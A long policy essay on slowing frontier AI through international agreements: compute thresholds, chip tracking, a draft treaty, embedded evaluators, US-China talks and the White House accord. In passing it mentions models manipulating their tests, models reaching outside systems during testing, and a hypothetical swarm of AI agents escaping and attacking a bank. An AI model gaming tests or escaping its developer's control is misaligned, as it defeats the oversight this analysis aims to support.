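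*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the International Atomic Energy Agency with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment sites in the early 2000s. The agency's inspectors did establish much of what Iran had done, but an Iranian opposition group publicly named the main site, Natanz, in 2002, before the inspectors had visited it. An AI agency would probably also depend on informants.

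The IAEA also has no power to halt the weapons programs of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, where it inspects only the civilian sites they volunteer. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads while the agency checked other countries' reactors. The two governments eventually limited their arsenals through treaties with each other. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that, from the 1970s on, those treaties let each side monitor the other by its own means, such as satellites, and barred interference with that monitoring.

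A US-China agreement to slow AI would resemble those treaties more than ordinary IAEA safeguards, because the inspected countries would be the ones leading the race. An IAEA for AI would be better suited to stopping other countries from joining the race once the two leaders had agreed on terms.

### Which parts of the analogy hold

| In nuclear safeguards | The closest thing in AI | Does the comparison hold? |
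|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Partly, since inspectors can count chips but each year's methods need fewer of them |
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Chip factories and large data centers | Mostly, for the largest sites |
| Records of material entering and leaving | Logs of how companies use their chips | Partly, since one chip can do permitted and forbidden work |
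| Bomb designs, useless without material | Algorithms | Poorly, since a better algorithm reduces the number of chips needed |
| Theft, which leaves a shortage | Copied model weights | No, since the original stays where it was |
| Human weapons scientists | AI systems that do research | No, since a developer can run thousands of copies |

The comparison is strongest for hardware. A frontier developer needs thousands of specialized chips, which require buildings, electricity and cooling. An inspector can read a serial number without understanding how the chip works, just as a nuclear inspector can measure plutonium without being able to design a bomb. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that checking an AI system's capabilities is different because the inspectors must be about as capable as the people or systems they inspect.

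Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, have no good nuclear equivalent. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the plant 8 kg short, but a thief can copy a model and leave every file in place. The copy might then run on chips that inspectors have never seen.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem for a slowdown. Past trends suggest that they cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If plutonium behaved this way, a significant quantity would fall from 8 kg today to 2.7 kg next year and 0.9 kg the year after. The IAEA would have to measure ever smaller amounts at ever more sites to maintain the same level of oversight.

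### What a compute threshold would miss

Most thresholds in AI law are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer operations than that.

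Some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI capability. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, and that AI could advance faster even without much bigger training runs, because AI was doing more of the research. He wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research, as well as the size of a single training run, IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

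A lower threshold helps only for a while. If the compute needed keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. The disclosure covered only "most" of Anthropic's models, so the strongest may well have used more than 10²⁶. Nesov is right that a compute limit could still hold back the very best models, but it would have to be much lower than 10²⁶ to stop companies from building anything as good as most of the 2026 Claude models.

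Regulators could instead measure the models themselves. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.1 (the natural logarithm of 8), and one that gives it one in six has a loss of about 1.8. Each company would promise not to go below an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

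Loss has an advantage over a count of operations because it falls when a company finds a better pretraining algorithm as well as when it buys more chips. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which companies teach models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how well they do AI research. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, but wrote that a complete pacing regime would have to make up for the drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

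### A draft treaty

The most detailed treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and includes the full treaty text in an appendix. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and hold the first seats on its governing council.

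The draft would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ceiling is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶, and well below what existing models such as DeepSeek-R1 used (about 4 × 10²⁴). Companies could keep running their existing models. The draft would therefore come closer to halting frontier development than to the pacing that company leaders have asked for, and the halt might last for decades.

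The coalition would locate existing chips and track new ones. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or weaken the monitoring. This ban is its most controversial part, but Scher and colleagues have a good reason for it. If better algorithms kept reducing the compute needed for dangerous AI, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough, and governments could hardly monitor them all. A single discovery can also bring that point years closer. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold.

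Countries that broke the agreement would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then other measures to disrupt their projects. The proposal concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, so it includes a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcing a compute limit into three tasks. Inspectors have to track new chips, find hidden existing ones, and make sure that known chips are not being used for forbidden work.

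New chips are the easiest part of a slowdown to verify. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. An agency could follow every chip from the factory to a registered data center. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of sites.

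Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but the large data centers it had identified held only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which might leave about a million unaccounted for. Epoch used public information and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably find more.

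Satellites mainly help find large data centers. In one study, software for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site that drew more than 10 megawatts, the power that about 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. With so few small sites, the exact cut-off is uncertain. Cooling equipment plausibly explains the difference. A 10-megawatt data center has large cooling towers or chillers that are unusual for a building its size, while one with 1,000 H100s has the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

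We can roughly estimate what clusters of these sizes could do by assuming that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ | How easily could outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | Hardly at all |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | With difficulty |
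| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | Usually, unless someone is hiding it |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | Probably, even if someone is hiding it |

The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips makes sense on these figures, since a cluster that size would need about five years to reach the ceiling. But a secret site with 1,000 chips could reach it in a month, and satellites might well miss the site. The highest threshold, 10²⁶, is the easiest to police, but it would now leave out many frontier models. If countries lower it to catch those models, violators will need fewer chips and be harder to find.

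Whistleblowers could fill some of the gap. Scher suggests paying them and offering asylum to their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret AI project needs skilled staff, any of whom could report it. But if AI systems took over the research, fewer people would know about the project.

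Export controls could give inspectors some practice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live video tours of data centers in which the auditor directs the camera, and random requests for a customer to return particular chips at short notice. A customer who has secretly passed the chips on would struggle to comply. These checks, much like IAEA inspections, detect violations but don't punish them.

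### Checking what the chips are doing

Physical inspection of a known data center is possible today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites one assessment that found no technical obstacle to regular visits. But visits take a lot of labor, and a company could change what its chips are doing as soon as the inspectors leave. The strictest level of audit that researchers have described, with surprise visits and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

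Between visits, inspectors can measure a data center's power use and network traffic. They can also rerun a sample of the work a company has declared and check whether the results match. Chips could report on their own activity too, but China and the United States might each distrust reports from the other's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes up this problem, building on earlier proposals for equipment outside the chips that would record the traffic crossing a data center's boundary in a form the owner cannot alter later without detection.

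If inspectors still could not tell what a site was doing, they could have its chips switched off, which is easy to verify. That would work for a pause, but a slowdown is harder to verify because the chips stay on and can run a model for customers in the morning and train the next one in the afternoon.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to verify that a company is slowing down. The company would log everything its chips do, including who started each job and which code and data it used. Software and people would sort the jobs into those that could make models more capable and those that could not. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In their example, a company that is not slowing down uses 66% of its compute to make models more capable, while one that is slowing down uses 20% for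 this and 51% to serve customers.

This method is commercially attractive because a company can move compute from research to paying customers. However, it limits research compute rather than the speed of progress. A company that cut its research compute to a third would advance as fast as before if its methods became three times as efficient. Dean and Larsen also warn that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, which might rent chips elsewhere or label capability research as safety work. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

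Any such system may be unable to detect very small experiments. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He calls a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large model, so researchers need big clusters to learn which are worth using. Inspectors at those clusters could look for unfamiliar methods in the training code, which might reveal the results of a secret laboratory they had not found.

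### Evaluators inside the company

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could see much of what satellites and chip registers miss. They would check that a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organizations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things for them to track: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

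Bank supervision, Amodei's model for the evaluators, has a mixed record. American supervisors have a legal right to see a bank's books, and some work full-time on a single large bank. But when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, who had seen many of its problems but had not used their legal powers forcefully enough. Scher mentions a closer parallel in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978 and can order a plant to shut down.

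Evaluators from METR tried something similar at Anthropic in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

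METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. So an agency that monitored only training compute could have missed a doubling in the pace of progress.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, so the public cannot see much of the basis for METR's conclusions. The company wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

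Anthropic has a serious reason for withholding this information, because publishing its best methods could speed up the race that the evaluators were there to help slow. But inspectors would need the same information to verify a slowdown. Although the evaluators saw it, they would still have to convince others. A Chinese official would have to take an American nonprofit's word about an American company, and an American official would have the same problem with Chinese evaluators' findings about Alibaba.

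Inspectors from both countries could work together, but each side would fear that the other's inspectors were spies. Scher describes a possible solution in which an AI system reads a company's code and reports only whether it breaks the rules. Both governments would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the system and that it was reading all the code.

METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, a figure close to the one Dean and Larsen want auditors to verify. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, a concern that bank supervisors do not have.

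Even with good access, the measurements are rough. METR's main estimate, based on an index of test scores, was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If a treaty had limited Anthropic to 1.5 times its earlier rate, the main estimate would have suggested a violation, but Anthropic could have pointed to other analyses that put it under the limit.

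The measurements may also get worse. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Once the best models score nearly full marks on a test, the test is of little use for measuring how much better the next model is.

### A pact without trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries could still make a useful agreement. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body. She thinks the two governments are unlikely to agree on surveillance, censorship or the military use of AI, but that neither would gain from losing control of an AI system. She therefore proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs and on what each must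 do if those signs appear, rather than on a permanent speed limit.

The warning signs could include AI doing much more AI research on its own, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, a sharp rise in biological or cyber capabilities, or an unusual jump in chip use. If these signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both sides would have to slow or pause specified kinds of development before anyone reached it. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The chance of being caught cheating only has to be high enough, and the consequences serious enough, to make complying the better choice. The penalty in the earlier example works the same way.

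This would improve on the company proposals that call for a slowdown "when needed", because the governments would agree on what counts as needed before either had an immediate reason to dispute it. They would still need inspectors. Outsiders might notice a sudden jump in chip use, but only someone with access to a laboratory can tell how much of its research is done by AI.

Companies and evaluators can also disagree about whether a warning sign has appeared. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed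 with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Those two organizations were on good terms and looking at the same data. Two rival governments would have far more reason to argue over the difference between 1.97 and 2. An agreement could reduce such disputes by naming who decides, and by requiring a slowdown as soon as the evaluators find it plausible that AI has crossed a threshold. That requirement would lead to some false alarms, each of which would delay useful products.

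The time available for such arguments may be short. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries in which either could secretly carry on. Chips keep improving and accumulating during the pause, so the later a secret project starts, the faster it can catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time the other country has to notice and respond. The pause holds only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than it gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, the pause holds for almost 19 months, or almost 32 if the cost of monitoring is halved.

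The exact figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but they are a good reason to develop cheaper monitoring and agree on penalties before a pause begins. The IAEA has often worked more slowly. About three and a half years passed between the public exposure of Natanz and the agency's referral of Iran to the Security Council, longer than the pause lasts in either version of Gan's example.

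## How have governments responded to the companies' appeals?

By early December 2026, no government had agreed to slow AI development. The United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks and warn each other of serious incidents. President Trump had obtained voluntary promises from six American companies, and members of Congress had drafted bills that would go much further. France, the United Nations and Britain had each tried to start a broader effort. The governments' responses matter because only governments can sign a treaty or make companies obey it.

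### Washington's position before September

The Trump administration began from the view that regulation was holding American AI back. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, summarizes the White House's plan, which included removing regulations and considering each state's "AI climate" in funding decisions. The plan also supported evaluations of AI systems, national security assessments and research into how models work internally, so officials already accepted that somebody should look for dangerous abilities.

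US officials did not accept that anyone abroad should have authority over American companies. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. White House officials responded similarly in May 2026, when OpenAI suggested a global body that would include China. This position left room for agreements to exchange information, but hardly any for a foreign inspector who could find an American company in breach.

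### Trump's objections

Trump answered Amodei's September appeal within a day, saying that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. He held the same position when he met President Xi Jinping in Washington later that month. Mills reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) that Trump intended to "leave it exactly where it is" on regulation and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. But no American law limits the speed of AI development, so prosecutors cannot charge a company for racing.

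According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. On 2 October, a week after he agreed to a dialogue with Xi on AI risks, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down calls for the US and China to cooperate on the subject.

Putnam argued that a leader who opposes a deal can usually prevent it even if the legislature would have accepted it, because the leader does the negotiating. Trump's objections therefore narrowed the range of possible agreements more than a few hostile senators could have. They also gave Beijing a reason to expect American companies to keep racing, which makes holding back less attractive in an assurance game. But a president can change his mind faster than a legislature can, and by November Trump's opposition had softened slightly.

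### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence", the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". The accord therefore covers today's frontier models as well as the far more capable systems that most people mean by the term.

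The signers were Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Their text fills one page, with a second for the signatures. As Mascellino explained in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

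1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure its models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
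4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. An invitation from the president may ease their lawyers' concerns about such meetings, but a voluntary accord cannot exempt the companies from competition law.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signers acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law and promised to follow them in the meantime. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force.

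The accord has two advantages over most of the companies' earlier pledges: it does not depend on what rivals do, and it provides for outside auditors. However, it has no penalty, and none of its four layers limits speed. A company could double its rate of progress and still comply if its controls kept up. The auditors report to the company's own board, so unless the company publishes their findings, a rival in California or Beijing learns nothing that would make it more willing to slow down.

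The accord could make a later agreement on audits easier, since companies that have accepted outside auditors would struggle to argue to Congress that auditing is unworkable. It could also reduce the pressure on Congress to act. Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". If other officials share Sacks's view, the accord will have made a binding rule less likely.

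### What Trump and Xi agreed

Experts expected little from the Washington summit before it took place. On 14 September, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose title also advised readers not to count the two leaders out. Both pieces of advice held up fairly well.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks the weekend before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up a channel for AI emergencies, which some people compared to the Cold War "red telephone".

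The summit ended on 25 September with the two governments agreeing on that channel and on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, which is due to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except in what they call the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence" and said that both sides had agreed to the term, but the Chinese version called it "AI", as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

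Neither government promised to limit anything. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there were "no specific new AI developments", Mills reported. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, was more positive in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), where he saw the emphasis on regular contact between officials and on managing crises as an attempt to make relations more durable. Durability matters because the two governments' first official dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, was not followed by a second round under President Biden.

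The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese bank. Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate and retaliate, unless American officials quickly told them what had happened and how to stop the agents. That would require the company to tell its own government promptly, and the government to admit an embarrassing failure to a rival. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

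The hotline does not help either country check whether the other has slowed down. At most, a few honest warnings over it might build some of the trust a larger agreement would need.

On 10 November, more than six weeks after the summit, Bessent still described the channel as one the two sides had agreed to establish. In *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation and careful handling of differences at the same dinner as Bessent, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

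*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add any. He said the two had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not discussed how to define it, which they would need to do before they could limit it.

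These meetings slightly widened the range of possible agreements. The least ambitious deal on Amodei's list was a ban on obviously dangerous uses, and even that would require more of each country than a hotline does. Sharing test methods would be a step towards the second deal on his list. But just before the Shenzhen meeting, the US tightened its limits on chip exports, and China would probably want chips, among other things, in return for accepting a slower pace.

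### What China says it wants

China supported discussions within the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI before most of the companies made their appeals. It did so in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which its Foreign Ministry published in October 2023. The initiative also said that AI should always remain under human control, a point President Xi Jinping repeated in Washington in September 2026, and opposed exclusive groups and barriers that stop other countries from developing AI.

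In July 2025, three days after the White House published its action plan, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The organization's stated aims were cooperation on innovation, wider access to AI for developing countries and better-coordinated rules, none of which requires inspecting laboratories or slowing them down.

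The Chinese position therefore fits some of the companies' proposals much better than others. It is fairly close to OpenAI's 2023 proposal for a universal agency. Altman's American-led forum, which would withhold technology from nonmembers, is almost exactly the kind of exclusive group that China opposes. Amodei paired his proposed slowdown with limits on chips for China, and Stan reported that Beijing called the plan a Cold War script. Pairing the two may have made an agreement with China harder to reach.

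The United States and China could make four kinds of agreement, from least to most demanding: warning each other of incidents, comparing test methods, joining a common standards body, and accepting the same limit on the speed of AI development. Washington's public statements allow the first two. Beijing's allow the first three, and perhaps the fourth if it gave China access to chips and did not keep it permanently in second place. The two governments have agreed on the first and started discussing the second, which are the two that both governments' statements allow.

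On this reading, the United States could win domestic approval for a narrower range of agreements than China could. But Chinese officials risk little by supporting a UN institution that the United States has already rejected, just as a company risks little by promising to slow down if others do when none of them will. The officials' response to a request to send inspectors to Alibaba or DeepSeek would be better evidence of what they would accept.

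### Four bills in Congress

Even if Trump and Xi agreed to limit the speed of AI development, American officials would need legal power to impose that limit on companies. Several proposals in Congress would create some of that power. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

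| Proposal | Main sponsor | What it would do | Could it slow development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Create the regulator, but set no binding federal safety standards | Only by blocking a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Require approval before the release of an advanced model | It would delay releases, though not necessarily internal use |
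| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | One Republican among its backers | Put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that affect third parties | Yes, the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits | Yes, it would pause advanced development |

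As of 4 December, none of them was law. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to what company leaders have asked for, since it covers both embedded evaluators and the pace of progress. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028. That is four months after the date by which OpenAI thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of its research.

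The Sanders-Casar bill goes well beyond what the companies want. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill's definitions would cover existing systems. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which is closer to what Amodei himself has warned about.

A domestic law could also make an American promise more believable abroad. In the earlier example of involuntary defection, a government that was 90% likely to want an agreement but only 70% likely to get it accepted at home had a 63% chance of slowing down, just short of the confidence its rival needed. If the necessary American law already existed, the 70% might rise to 95%, and the chance that America slows down to about 86%. But if Beijing thought the president was only 50% likely to want to keep the agreement, that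 chance would be less than half, even if he were 95% likely to be able to carry it out.

The bills have therefore not yet widened the range of international agreements that could win domestic approval in the United States, though the SAFE AI Act would if it passed. Trump could veto any of them, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

### The Paris Call, the United Nations and the G20

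Other governments cannot slow AI development in the United States and China, but they can write rules that those two countries might later adopt. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

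The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. At the White House six weeks earlier, Google and Meta had accepted outside auditors, so a general objection to outside checks would not explain why they did not sign. Without the two leading countries, the Paris Call can do little to ease the race between them. Its alerts could still be useful, especially if smaller countries gain a right to hear about accidents that affect them.

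On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That is a short deadline compared with the IAEA, which was created more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so most of the work would fall to his successor. The deadline gives governments a target date, but it does not change what the United States or China would accept.

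Britain plans to take up AI during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. Unlike the Paris Call's signers, the G20 includes both the United States and China. Its leaders work by consensus, so either country could block a text it disliked, and any statement they agree on would not be binding.

The G20 has nevertheless created a lasting institution before. At a 2009 summit in London, its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and monitors risks to the banking system. They acted after a crisis had cost their countries a great deal of money. Britain would be trying to get a comparable result for AI before a disaster of that size. Until the G20 agrees on something, the plan is only an opportunity to widen the range of agreements.

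### Did company pressure make a difference?

The clearest documented response came from the United Nations. In June 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI proposed its agency, Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favor an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He told reporters that the loudest alarms were coming from developers and that the world had to take their warnings seriously. He also pointed out that only member states could create such an agency, and they did not create one.

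For the responses of 2026, the evidence is weaker:

| Response | What is documented | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six company leaders signed it, 17 days after Amodei's essay | That his call for a slowdown prompted it |
| Trump-Xi dialogue and hotline | Bessent pressed for the channel, and OpenAI had publicly favored a body including China since May | That company warnings persuaded either government |
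| SAFE AI draft | It includes evaluators inside companies and limits on pace, both of which Amodei had proposed | That its drafters took the ideas from him |
| Paris Call | Ten companies signed it | That they helped keep its terms weak, or made it possible |
| Guterres's one-year appeal | Altman had asked the Security Council for global standards in September | That Altman's request influenced the deadline |

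The timing of these decisions is poor evidence that the companies' appeals influenced them, because a run of accidents came just before many of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models reached outside systems during testing. The accord includes a promise to prevent this, but none of its four layers reflects Amodei's request for limits on the rate of progress. This suggests the accidents shaped the accord's contents more than the calls for a slowdown did.

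It is also hard to tell how much the companies' appeals influenced the summit. The Atlantic Council attributed AI's place at the top of the agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. Company leaders had helped to raise that concern, but so had the break-in at Hugging Face, which would have worried officials even if no executive had written about it.

Company support may also have mattered most for measures that placed little burden on the companies. At the White House, they all accepted audits, and nobody asked them to slow down. A vote on the SAFE AI draft would test their influence better, because its power to limit the growth of capabilities would affect their main business.

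## Do the companies' actions match what they ask for?

A company gives up almost nothing by asking for a slowdown, so its intentions are clearer when it sacrifices sales, staff time or a lead it could have kept. Even such a sacrifice isn't proof, since a company that means to race later may give up a lot now to win its rivals' trust. The sacrifice is stronger evidence if the company wouldn't have made it anyway and can't easily reverse it.

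By that standard, the record is mixed. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed work on their most advanced models, but only by weeks. Both have also asked lawmakers for weaker rules than their public warnings suggest, and Anthropic has raised $81 billion on the stock market.

### Six weeks without pretraining

On 30 November 2026, in the second part of his essay on pacing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

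Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and about a tenth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese one.

The financial cost of the delay is harder to estimate. In August, Kahn (2026) put Anthropic on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, or about $7.5 billion every six weeks. But the company kept selling its existing models during the delay, so it lost only the extra revenue the new one would have earned. If the new model would have raised sales by a fifth, the six-week delay cost about $1.5 billion in revenue.

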